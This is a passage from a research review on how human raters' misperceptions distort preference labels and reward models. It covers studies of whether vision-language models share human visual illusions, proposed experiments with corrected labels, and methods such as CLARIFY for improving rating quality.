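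They illustrate this with a simplified robot hand that moves on a two-by-two grid and should press a button in one of the squares. The rater watches from below and can't see how high the hand or the button is, but does see whether the hand presses. A model that allows a different reward for pressing in each arrangement of hand and button leaves ambiguity, because it could reward a press in one arrangement and penalise it equally in the mirror image without changing the rater's feedback. Assuming that the rater doesn't care about the scene's orientation rules this out, and the feedback then determines the values.

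One proposal for realistic tasks is to build a covering model from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. One version of the model would process the full record of events, and its internal activity would stand in for the true features. A second version would process only what the rater saw, and its internal activity should represent what the rater believed. Developers would fit weights that predict the raters' feedback from the second version's activity, then apply the same weights to the first version's activity to score new behaviour. The proposal relies on evidence that weighted sums of a model's internal activity often correspond to concepts people use.

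The difficult part is giving the second version the rater's blind spots. If the rater only lacks information, the same model could process the restricted view. For a rater who misreads a full view, Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They acknowledge that a model can imitate a person in its answers without doing so internally. It may output "four boats" when asked to imitate the rater but still represent five. The fitted weights would then represent the rater's choice as a dislike of accurate captions, which is the error the method is supposed to prevent.

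The main results also assume that raters give each observation a numerical score, whereas ordinary preference data consists of comparisons. Comparisons fix scores only up to an added constant. When the method uses the internal activity of foundation models, this ambiguity can lead to wrong values for new behaviour. The 2025 paper reports no experiments. It suggests starting with simulated raters whose beliefs are known, and calls the construction of the second version the most precarious assumption.

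### The risk of a wrong model of the rater

The main objection to this approach is that inferences about a person's values are only as good as the model of that person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much errors in the model can distort the inferred reward. They considered learning from demonstrations, in which a program watches a person perform a task and infers the reward they were pursuing. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ.

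Hong and colleagues first show that a person can be very close to the assumed model and still have their reward inferred badly. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value. To prove this, they construct a person who departs from the model only at the recorded actions. Such a driver might especially favour a steering angle of 12.3 degrees but not 12.2 or 12.4.

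They don't expect real people to behave like this, and they prove a second result that excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. This roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most $2/c$ times the average divergence between the person and the model, where $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. In experiments with simulated biases and with real demonstrations, small errors in the model also did not produce large errors in the reward. But the assumption can fail, as it does in a simple navigation task the researchers describe.

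Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model are completely harmless. They count an error as harmless if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward always ranks policies as the true reward does or, on a looser standard, has the same best policies. An error meets either standard only if the person behaves exactly as the assumed model would under some equivalent reward. For example, an error that doubles every inferred reward is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that makes the inferred reward wrongly rank hovering above grasping is not. The ranking standard is strict, since even an error that only swaps two nearly equal policies fails it.

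The same objection applies to ordinary training, which also models the rater, as someone who sees everything. To improve on that, a belief model only has to be closer to the truth. In the harbour example, the accurate caption wins 34% of comparisons. Under the correct values, a model that assumes everyone sees five boats, and allows only for slips, would predict 90%. A model that puts the share of raters who overlook the boat at 75%, instead of the true 70%, would predict 30%. The divergence from the raters' real behaviour is about 0.91 for the first model and 0.004 for the second. A rough estimate of a strong shared error can therefore be a clear improvement, although the two-camera example shows that a large enough error in the belief model can make matters worse than no correction.

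Collecting more comparisons will not repair a wrong model. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, show this for a related problem in which the learning system, rather than the rater, sees only part of the situation and must estimate the rest. More comparisons shrink only one part of their upper bound on the error in the learned reward. The other part depends on how accurately the system models the hidden situation.

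### Learning a person's perceptual bias

Developers can't in general learn both the belief model and the values from the same labels because, as the flip-rate examples showed, a false belief and an unusual preference can produce identical choices. But if developers already know what a person wants, that person's actions are evidence of what the person believes. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) used this idea to estimate people's perceptual biases, then altered what people saw to offset them.

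Their clearest case is a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft by firing thrusters on its left and right. Players tended to land at an unsafe angle, and the researchers suspected that they underestimated the craft's tilt. The method has three steps:

1. Record how the person plays, and calculate how a good player with the same goal would act at each angle.
2. Find the distortion of the angle that best explains the person's actions. If someone reacts to a tilt of 20 degrees as a good player would react to 10, they probably perceive it as about 10.
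3. Reverse the distortion on the screen. A separate indicator shows more tilt than there really is, so that the angle the person perceives is close to the true one.

Twelve people played ten rounds without help and then ten with the altered indicator. The method found that players underestimated the tilt, by amounts that varied from person to person, and it exaggerated the indicator accordingly. With the altered indicator, players kept the craft significantly more level and reported that its tilt was easier to judge. The rounds without help came first because the method learned from them, so practice may explain some of the gain. Reddy and colleagues point to a sharp improvement when the help began, which practice alone would probably not produce.

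The same people did three other tasks. In one, participants had to find their way around a simulated building using a map and messages about nearby objects. The researchers had left some objects off the map. The method learned from participants' movements that messages about objects missing from the map didn't help them, so it mentioned other objects instead, and participants reached their goals faster. Each participant's data were too noisy to use alone, so the researchers pooled the data, which they could do because everyone's map had the same gaps.

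In the remaining tasks, the researchers specified the person's limitation in advance rather than learning it. Players of a driving game with a delayed picture drove much better when the program showed a prediction of the current scene. People who saw handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time recognised them with 74.2% accuracy when the program chose informative rows, compared with 71.7% when the rows were random.

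None of these tasks involved preference pairs, but the approach could apply to rating. Raters could first do a task with a known goal, such as steering a robot's hand to an object, and a program could use their actions to estimate how far they misjudge the distance between the two. The program could then exaggerate that distance in the clips, or developers could leave the clips unchanged and use the estimate to model what raters believed they saw. OpenAI also changed the display to correct raters' beliefs when it drew thick white lines into the robot scene, but it did not model anyone's perception.

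Altering the display works only if the program's estimate of the situation is more accurate than the person's. In the landing game, the program had the exact angle. If its estimate is wrong, the altered display will give the person a false belief, and raters who see only the altered clip may have no way to notice the error.

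## Do models acquire human misperceptions?

If most raters overlook the fifth boat in the harbour photograph, training on their labels can teach a captioning model to write "four". It is much harder to tell whether today's models have picked up misperceptions in this way. A model may misjudge a picture because it learned the mistake from people, but the picture could also mislead people and models independently. There are three separate claims here, and each needs its own evidence:

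- **The model gives the same wrong answers as people.** Researchers can test this by comparing answers to the same inputs and allowing for chance overlap.
- **The model answers from the image, not from remembered text.** Researchers can change the image and check whether the answers change with it.
- **The model learned the error from human labels.** Researchers have to change the labels and train the model again.

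Many studies compare answers or change images, but very few change the labels.

### How much human and machine errors overlap

People and models both do badly on blurred or cluttered pictures, so their errors overlap to some extent whatever the cause. Researchers therefore measure error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose a person misreads 20 pictures out of 100 and a model misreads 10. If they erred independently, they would both be wrong on about 2 pictures and both right on about 72, which makes 74 matches. If they actually share 7 errors, there are 84 matches:

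$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.38$$

*LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on unfamiliar kinds of images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted distorted photographs by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy, because clear pictures produce too few errors to compare and people can only guess at pictures they cannot recognise. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model's error consistency with people approached that between two people. On moderately distorted pictures, several models came close to the agreement between two people on a stricter measure, which is how often two viewers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category.

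In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 153 people with 20 models on 960 questions about pictures. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after the picture. Their accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the picture briefly and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.4 for the models whose errors best matched people's, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others under the easiest conditions.

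The strongest models and people who took their time missed more of the same questions than their accuracy and the questions' difficulty would predict. Kang and colleagues stress that this overlap is not evidence that people and models process pictures in the same way. Each model also correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most of these people got wrong. For the stronger models, 76% of these questions came from three tests that made up only 30% of the total. The researchers suggest that some details were too small for people to make out on the screen. Raters with the same screens would mark these correct answers as wrong.

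Models are also poor at predicting people's errors. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models what a person would answer under a given viewing condition, such as after a glimpse. Asking this changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers but brought them no closer to people's answers. The result gives reason to doubt Lang and Forré's proposal to model a rater's beliefs by asking a model to think like a typical human evaluator.

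*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studied classifiers trained on human labels that included mistakes. The researchers used 40,000 of the small CIFAR-10 photographs, with three human labels for each, and tried 13 training methods. The human labels were about 82% accurate, while the classifiers reached 84.5% to 90.0% on other photographs. The classifiers' remaining errors resembled each other more than they resembled people's errors, even when the classifiers were trained on different sets of human labels.

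A classifier therefore doesn't simply reproduce its raters' errors. But Liu and colleagues chose training methods that resist wrong labels, and the three sets of human labels often contained different mistakes. Independent errors like these tend to average out in training. The experiment doesn't show what happens when most raters misread a picture in the same way.

### Recalling a famous figure

Visual illusions can help test whether a model has acquired human misperceptions, because most people misjudge them in a known direction and a ruler or colour meter gives the right answer. But famous illusions appear with explanations in many books and web pages, so a model may recognise the figure and repeat the explanation without comparing the lengths or colours in the picture.

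*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on look-alikes of ten well-known illusions. In the Müller-Lyer look-alike, for example, the arrows' shafts really did have very different lengths. The leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions and even reported illusions in some plain control pictures. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly every look-alike as an illusion.

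These are not human misperceptions. A model that recalls the famous explanation is right where people are wrong, and wrong where people are right:

| Two lines with fins at their ends | What most people report | What a model reports from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in length | One is longer (wrong) | They are equal (right) |
| Clearly unequal | One is longer (right) | They are equal (wrong) |

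*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on six illusions and on altered versions with the opposite answer. Four of the five did better on the originals. On the altered versions, the models gave the well-known but false answer 78% of the time. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 66% on the altered versions and 43% on the originals.

A model could also fail by answering about appearance when the question is about fact, or the reverse. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models about each separately and put the same questions to 52 people. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75.0% of images, Claude 3.5 for 60.7%, and people for 62.5%.

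The researchers then took the illusions that each model had gotten fully right and showed it fake versions, in which a circle might look larger and actually be larger. People answered both questions correctly every time. GPT-4o did so for 14.3% of the fakes and Claude 3.5 for none. Both models usually identified which circle looked larger, but answered that the circles were equal in size.

Recall explains GPT-4o's errors better than Claude's. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the misleading surroundings from the fakes, the share of images on which GPT-4o made this error fell from 81.0% to 38.1%. Claude's share fell only from 94.1% to 88.2%, so Claude may simply have tended to call similar shapes equal.

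In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models in the same way on 27 illusions, with altered versions of varying strength. A model got credit for a picture only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as whether two lines were the same and whether they were different.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original without misleading surroundings | Altered without misleading surroundings |
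|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

Altering the picture lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 87 points when the familiar surroundings were present and by 44 points when they were absent. The familiar surroundings roughly doubled the drop, which is good evidence of recall. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell by about 40 points either way. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, failed on both kinds of altered picture, probably because it could not detect the differences. Sun and colleagues conclude that different models give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

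The models were also told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy then rose by 64 points on the altered pictures but fell by 84 points on the originals. The instruction may have caused the surroundings to mislead the model as they mislead people, or it may have caused the model to switch from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different". Repeating the instruction on pictures without the surroundings would help distinguish these explanations.

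Newer models can do well on visual illusions with help. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to weaken the misleading surroundings or add reference lines, then took the majority of five answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The majority answer was right for 90.48% of 630 test images.

*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes models' tendency to report illusions to their training data, where nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one. It argues that models probably did not inherit human perceptual weaknesses from text, because people can be fooled in either direction, while the models mostly reported illusions that weren't there. This explanation is reasonable for errors on altered versions of famous illusions, but a model could still share human errors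 on figures it has never read about.

### An illusion that models cannot name

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture that very little has been written about. A short slanted line lies inside a circle at the lower left, and 11 dots run down the right edge. Viewers estimate which dot the line would hit if it continued. The correct answer is the topmost dot, but only 6 of 131 people chose it. Earlier research found that people perceive nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are, which would make the line seem to hit a lower dot.

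Five vision-language models made errors in the same direction. The researchers asked every person and model to count from the top and, separately, from the bottom:

| | Average answer from the top | Average answer from the bottom | Average error, in dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
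| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

When counting from the top, the models chose the correct dot in only 2 of 299 answers.

The shared direction is weaker evidence than it seems because the correct dot is at the top of the column, so every possible error is downward. A model that always chose the middle dot, or picked dots at random, would be off by 5 dots on average, and three of the models come close to this. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered "about the fifth" whichever end it counted from, which could result from guessing while avoiding the extremes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini chose dots below the middle when counting from either end, so guessing near the middle doesn't explain their answers, but their errors were larger than people's. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the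 middle of the column, where errors could go either way.

Recall of this particular illusion probably doesn't explain the result. Four models failed to name it in any of 80 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three famous illusions every time. The check is less informative for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which named the famous illusions in only 4 of 60 attempts, but that model was released before the main publication that shows the figure.

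The researchers then examined the internals of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose weights are public. Its image encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a 64-layer language model uses to produce the answer. Using 68 similar pictures with lines at different angles, the researchers fitted a linear probe, which estimates one quantity from a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers. It recovered the line's angle to within about 2 degrees on average. Another probe recovered the correct dot to within 0.61 dots, whereas the model's answers were off by 4 to 6 dots.

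The encoder therefore kept the information needed for a much better answer, but the probe's success doesn't show that the language model could use it. The researchers trained the probe on the correct dots, so the probe could learn how to get from the angle to the dot, a step the language model had to work out on its own.

One test used a logit lens to find where the answer went wrong. A logit lens applies the model's final read-out step to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if processing stopped there. The test started the model's reply with "The line would hit the" and tracked the probability of each digit. The correct answer, "1", led in layers 35 to 45, with a peak probability of 40% to 50%. It lost the lead in later layers, and at the end "5" had a probability of 29% and "1" only 4%.

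Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as a correct answer that late layers overwrite. They may be right, but "1" could also lead in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the picture, for example because numbers often begin with it. With the starting phrase "The topmost dot is the", "1" stayed in the lead through the last layer, but "1" correctly completes that phrase whatever the line's angle. A better test would use a picture in which the line points to the seventh dot. If "7" led in the middle layers and the number of a lower dot then replaced it, the interpretation would be much stronger.

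Instructions hardly changed Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers, and only giving the answer away brought them close to the truth:

| Addition to the question | Average answer from the top |
|---|---|
| None | 5.45 |
| Name of the illusion | 5.35 |
| Instruction to ignore prior knowledge | 5.20 |
| Instruction to reason step by step about the picture | 5.10 |
| Hint against the usual error | 4.20 |
| The correct answer | 1.35 |

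The researchers also tried 390 introductions that, for example, described the viewer as a sniper or an octopus, or placed the viewer in dense fog. The average answer stayed between 5.52 and 6.40. A warning can't help a model that can't extend the line accurately, so these results are as consistent with a poor guess as with a deep perceptual bias.

The researchers suggest that the bias comes from human descriptions and labels, which record what people believe they saw. They did not test this. The evidence for the bias comes from one picture at one angle, and they could analyse the internal activity of only one model.

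### Asking what is there and how it looks

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), the same lead researcher drew 300 new images of 25 classical illusions in three versions. The normal version shows the illusion. The reversed version changes the misleading parts so that they favour the opposite answer or produce another form of the same illusion, and the control version leaves those parts out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking on and off, gave 460,800 answers in total.

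Each image came with eight kinds of instruction. One asked for the physical truth, and the other seven asked about appearance. Of those seven, one was a neutral question, one gave the model a false fact, and one warned it about appearances. Three others revealed that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, or its name. The last stated the true answer before asking how the picture looked.

The distinction between what is there and how it looks made a large difference:

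| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers when told the truth and asked how it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% |

A model's answer is correct if it describes one of two equal lines as looking longer to people. Most of the illusion answers in the last column are therefore not misperceptions, even though they match what people report.

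The low rates for the physical question don't prove that the models measured anything, because the familiar answer, such as "the lines are equal", was true in all the illusion images. Watanabe included lines and shapes with a real difference of 10% only in control images without the misleading parts, and Sonnet identified the difference in at least 99% of those cases. The test therefore leaves out the case that GPT-5 failed on in Sun and colleagues' study, where a familiar illusion contains a real difference.

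The reversed drawings show that many answers about appearance depended on the image. A model that always answers "top" would choose the illusion's side half the time across the original and reversed drawings. When told the true answer, Sonnet with thinking chose the illusion's side in 85% of the answers that named a side. By this measure and a similar one for yes-or-no questions, its answers depended on the drawing for 16 of the 25 illusions, compared with only 6 for Haiku without thinking.

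For five figures, some or all of the models gave the illusion answer even when the figure had been changed to remove the illusion. All the models reported a triangle in at least 90% of answers about a control version of the Kanizsa figure, whose notched discs faced outwards and so formed no triangle. They also usually reported a spiral in a Fraser figure without its twist, and movement in versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna–Brelstaff rings that do not seem to move. This is probably because they recognized the figure's general shape.

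The fifth figure is the rotating snakes, a still pattern that seems to turn. Every model usually said that a control version was rotating. But on the illusion images, Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction that the pattern's shading predicts, while Haiku gave the same direction whatever the shading. So a model can wrongly say that the control is rotating whether or not it responds to details of the drawing.

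Watanabe collected no answers from people and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research. Both models come from the same developer. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot show whether the models share something like human perception or have learned how people describe such figures.

### Where shared errors could come from

Models answer many questions about famous illusions by recalling the answer, and when a question asks how a picture looks, the answer that matches the illusion can be true. Neither fact explains every error models make about physical facts in new pictures. The main candidate explanations for those errors are human descriptions and regularities in the images themselves.

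A model could learn misperceptions from human descriptions, because most captions record what somebody thought they saw. If people often describe slopes as gentler than they are, a model could learn to do the same, even for a figure nobody has described. The evidence is indirect. In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2024), a model was less prone to illusions involving colours that its training text described more precisely, as with "dark blue" or "sky blue". This held in English, Chinese and Russian. It suggests that language affects these errors, but doesn't show that false descriptions caused them.

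Regularities in images could mislead any learner. A patch that looks grey in a dark part of a scene is often a light surface in shadow. A system that learns to allow for shadow will recognise surfaces more accurately in ordinary photographs, but it will misjudge the shade of a grey patch in a flat drawing with a dark background and no shadow. Similarly, a system that learns from charts whose values increase upwards could misread a chart with an inverted axis.

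There is direct evidence that such errors can arise without mistaken human labels. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, studied networks trained to remove noise or blur from images, or to correct for coloured light. These networks reproduced human responses to illusions, though how closely varied with their design and the size of the pattern. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) looked inside nine models and found clear traces of illusions in all those trained to remove noise, but weaker traces in those trained to tell images apart. The task a network is trained on therefore seems to affect how strongly it represents illusions.

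In the clearest case, Mao and colleagues trained image-only networks to classify which of two rectangles was darker, or whether they were the same. The labels came from pixel values, so they contained no human misperceptions, and the training images contained no illusions. The networks were more than 95% accurate on new images without illusions, but their accuracy fell when the background created one. Correct labels were therefore not enough to prevent errors on illusions, though the fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the networks made the same errors as people.

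*MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for comparing neural networks with people, notes that some studies find human-like illusions in networks while others find mixed or conflicting results. In one case, networks showed a human-like illusion of gloss after learning from unlabelled images, but not after learning from labelled ones. We would expect the opposite if the illusion came from human labels.

Image regularities are therefore enough to explain some illusions of brightness and colour. They may not explain errors in tasks that require reasoning about a picture, such as extending a line to a distant dot. Claude's answers to the 25 illusions suggest that several causes can operate in the same model.

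For some pictures, it isn't clear that the human-like answer is wrong. Mao and colleagues applied colour filters to photographs so that no red pixels remained, but people still described an athlete's uniform as red. That would be the right conclusion about the cloth under ordinary coloured light, so "red" is a misperception only if the question is about the pixels.

### Training on misperceived and corrected labels

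Studies of illusions usually test finished models. A model first learns from huge numbers of images with text, then from worked examples of following instructions, and often from preference pairs. Human errors could enter at any of these stages. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) reports little language bias (a tendency to follow patterns in text over the image) after the first stage, so it looks for the problem in instruction training. The paper doesn't test illusions, and none of the illusion studies described here compares a model before and after preference training.

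Networks can learn human misperceptions if the labels contain them. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kubota and colleagues trained image networks to match people's judgements of illusions. The networks came close to the human judgements and sometimes exaggerated them.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They generated thousands of realistic pictures with colour illusions and kept those that misled most of the five people who viewed each one. They then trained one copy of LLaVA, a small open vision-language model, to give answers that match the pixels and another to give the answers people gave. For two of the three kinds of illusion, the copy trained on pixel-matching answers gave the answer that matched the pixels more than 90% of the time. Training on human answers had a weaker effect.

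A third copy of the model learned both kinds of answer, each paired with a question about either the pixels or human perception. On illusions of contrast, it gave the answer that matched the pixels to 83.9% of questions about pixels, and the human answer to 79.0% of questions about perception. Before this training, the wording of the question had made little difference to its answers. Human answers can therefore be useful training data if the question makes clear that they describe how the image looks to people.

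These copies learned from example answers, not from preference pairs. There seems to be no published experiment that trains matched models on misperceived and corrected preference labels. It could work like this:

1. **Make new pictures with known answers.** A program draws harbours with half-hidden boats, charts with inverted axes and lines that point to various dots. It also draws a clear version of each, without the misleading feature.
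2. **Collect preferences and beliefs.** Raters choose between a true and a false caption, then report what they saw. This separates misperception from taste and slips.
3. **Prepare three sets of labels for the same pairs.** One contains the raters' original choices. In another, researchers correct only the choices that rest on a false belief. The last has as many wrong labels as the original, but spreads them randomly over all the pictures.
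4. **Train identical copies of one model.** Each copy learns from one set of labels, and another copy gets no preference training. Repeating every run several times shows how much the results vary by chance.
5. **Test on new pictures.** Some are of the same kinds as the training pictures, and others contain misleading features that were absent from training. Questions ask separately what is there and how it looks.

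Any set of wrong labels might make a model worse, so the copy trained on randomly placed errors serves as a control. If raters' misperceptions are causing the model's errors, the copy trained on the raters' original choices should make more human-like errors than the copy trained on labels with the same number of random errors.

| Main cause of human-like errors | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Raters' misperceptions in preference training | Errors are more common after training on the original choices than on corrected or randomly wrong ones |
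| Human descriptions in earlier training | Errors are present before preference training |
| Regularities in images | Errors are present before preference training, and also in image-only networks trained on correct labels |
| Recall of famous figures | Errors are rare on new kinds of figure, but common on altered versions of famous ones |
| Reports of appearance | Errors disappear when the question asks for the physical fact |

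On pictures like those in training, we would expect correcting the raters' misperceptions to change what the model writes. In the harbour example, training on the raters' original choices reduced how often the model wrote "five" from 90% of the time to 82% or about 1%, depending on the penalty weight. If researchers corrected the misperceptions but left the slips, the accurate caption would win 90% of comparisons, and by the same calculation the model would write "five" about 99% or almost 100% of the time.

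It is much less certain whether the error would spread to pictures that no rater has judged. A model trained by raters who overlook half-hidden boats might also begin to undercount half-hidden bicycles, or it might learn only to report fewer boats in harbours. If the error does spread, a few kinds of misread input could affect a model's answers much more widely.

Researchers could also use probes to check whether the model still encodes the fifth boat after training. If it does, the model has learned to leave the boat out of its answer, and training on a modest number of corrected labels might get it to include the boat again. If it doesn't, the model may have to relearn how to detect the boat.

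Separating the effect of human descriptions from that of regularities in the images would take more resources, because researchers would have to repeat the first stage of training. They could train one model on captions written by people and another on captions a program generated from an exact record of each scene. If both models then misjudged the same new pictures, human descriptions could not be the only cause.

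## How to reduce misperception in ratings

Developers can try to prevent misperceptions before training, whether or not models would have learned them. They can change what raters see, which pairs they judge, what they are asked, or how their labels are processed. Many of these remedies reduce independent errors but do little about errors that most raters share.

| What developers change | Independent error | Shared error |
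|---|---|---|
| **The view:** depth cues, a second camera, magnification, more time | Falls | Falls if the new view shows what raters missed |
| **The pairs:** clips that raters can tell apart | Falls | Mostly stays |
| **The raters and answers:** qualification tests, an "unsure" option | Falls | Mostly stays |
| **The question:** instructions about what to look for | Falls | May fall if it directs raters to the missed detail |
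| **The reward model's information:** captions or known answers | Little effect | Falls if the information is accurate |
| **The finished labels:** a second check | Falls | Falls if the checkers see more than the first raters did |
| **The judge:** AI beside or in place of people | Varies | Falls only where AI and people err on different inputs |

### A better view

An aid has to supply the information that raters are missing. OpenAI's white lines gave raters of the robot hand a depth cue, and a second camera could have shown them the gap between the hand and the object. Extra time with the single-camera clip would probably not have helped, because it would have added no new information. Magnification might reveal the half-hidden boat in the harbour photograph. Developers can also alter the display to offset a known bias, as Reddy and colleagues did for the perceived tilt of a spacecraft.

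None of the studies described here measured how much a second camera or a magnifier improves preference labels. The nearest figure comes from Kang and colleagues, whose participants were 14 points more accurate when they had unlimited time and knew the question in advance than when they got an 80-millisecond glimpse. Raters normally get much longer than 80 milliseconds, so giving them more time would probably help less.

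Even a modest improvement can matter a great deal if it brings the share of raters who make an error below half. The table applies the earlier calculation for the harbour captions, with 10% slips, a model that starts out writing "five" 90% of the time, and a penalty weight of 0.1:

| Raters who miss the fifth boat | Comparisons the accurate caption wins | How often the trained model writes "five" |
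|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 1% |
| 60% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 40% | 58% | Over 99% |

Giving raters more time isn't always worthwhile. Suppose raters take five times as long over each pair, and their random mistakes fall from 30% of labels to 10%. Developers would then need about a quarter as many labels for the same confidence, so the total rating time would rise slightly. For random mistakes, collecting more quick labels can therefore be the better choice. But if most raters overlook the boat at a glance, more quick labels won't correct the error, and a slower look may be well worth the extra time.

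### Pairs that raters can tell apart

Raters make more mistakes when two clips are similar, and common ways of choosing pairs tend to select similar ones. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, introduced a method that learns which clips raters can tell apart and asks about those. It works with a fixed collection of recorded clips:

1. Raters judge a random first batch, and can skip a pair if the clips are too similar to compare.
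2. A neural network represents each clip as a point, given by 16 numbers. Training moves two points apart if raters could choose between the clips, and together if they couldn't.
3. Training also uses which clip won. It places winners near other winners and losers near other losers, which stops the network from learning only whether clips differ.
4. For a new pair, the distance between the points indicates whether raters will see a difference. The software favours distances at which raters have usually been able to choose. Among the pairs that pass, it selects those on which several reward models disagree most.

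The third step compares two answered pairs at a time. If $w_1$ beat $l_1$ and $w_2$ beat $l_2$, training tries to make the distances $d$ satisfy

$$d(w_1, l_2) + d(w_2, l_1) > d(w_1, w_2) + d(l_1, l_2)$$

Because any two answered pairs can be combined, a hundred answers give nearly 5,000 combinations to learn from.

The researchers tested this on a simulated two-legged figure learning to walk. They compared CLARIFY with OPRL, a method that simply picks the pairs on which reward models disagree most. Raters gave 100 responses in each of three runs per method:

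| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which raters could choose | 63% | 53% |
| Choices that matched the simulator's reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average total reward of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

For every 100 questions, CLARIFY produced about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, while OPRL produced about 36 correct and 18 wrong. These are large gains, but the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, and there were only three runs.

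Choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear can reduce performance. When Mu and colleagues did this, the success rate of a simulated arm turning a dial fell from 78% to 61%, and the success rate in a sweeping task fell from 68% to 49%. They suggest that the selected pairs were too similar to one another. These tests used a simulated rater that skipped close pairs.

Fine distinctions also go unrated, although a reward model can sometimes infer them. Suppose raters never compare two good clips, A and B, but choose A over a poor clip 95% of the time and B over the same clip 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores A about 0.95 points above B. If the poor clip is so bad that A and B always beat it, the model can't infer from these comparisons which of the two is better. Moderately clear pairs are therefore more useful than extremely clear ones.

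CLARIFY learns from raters' own sense of whether they can tell two clips apart, so it can't detect mistakes that raters are confident about. Raters who mistook the hovering hand for a grasping one would have found it easy to choose between that clip and one of an idle hand. CLARIFY would treat this as a clear pair and might select more pairs like it for rating.

### Raters and questions

A qualification test can remove careless raters, but a test of ordinary images won't reveal who overlooks details such as a half-hidden boat. Developers could add photographs that people often misjudge and for which the correct answer is known. This helps only if some people are consistently better at noticing such details. Suppose everyone has the same 30% chance of noticing a hidden boat, and the test requires at least four correct answers out of five. About 3% of candidates would pass by luck, and they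 would still have only a 30% chance of noticing the boat in the next photograph.

An "unsure" option reduces guessing, but it doesn't help when a rater misperceives the input and feels sure of the answer. The 2017 robot experiments left "unsure" answers out of training, while CLARIFY learns from them.

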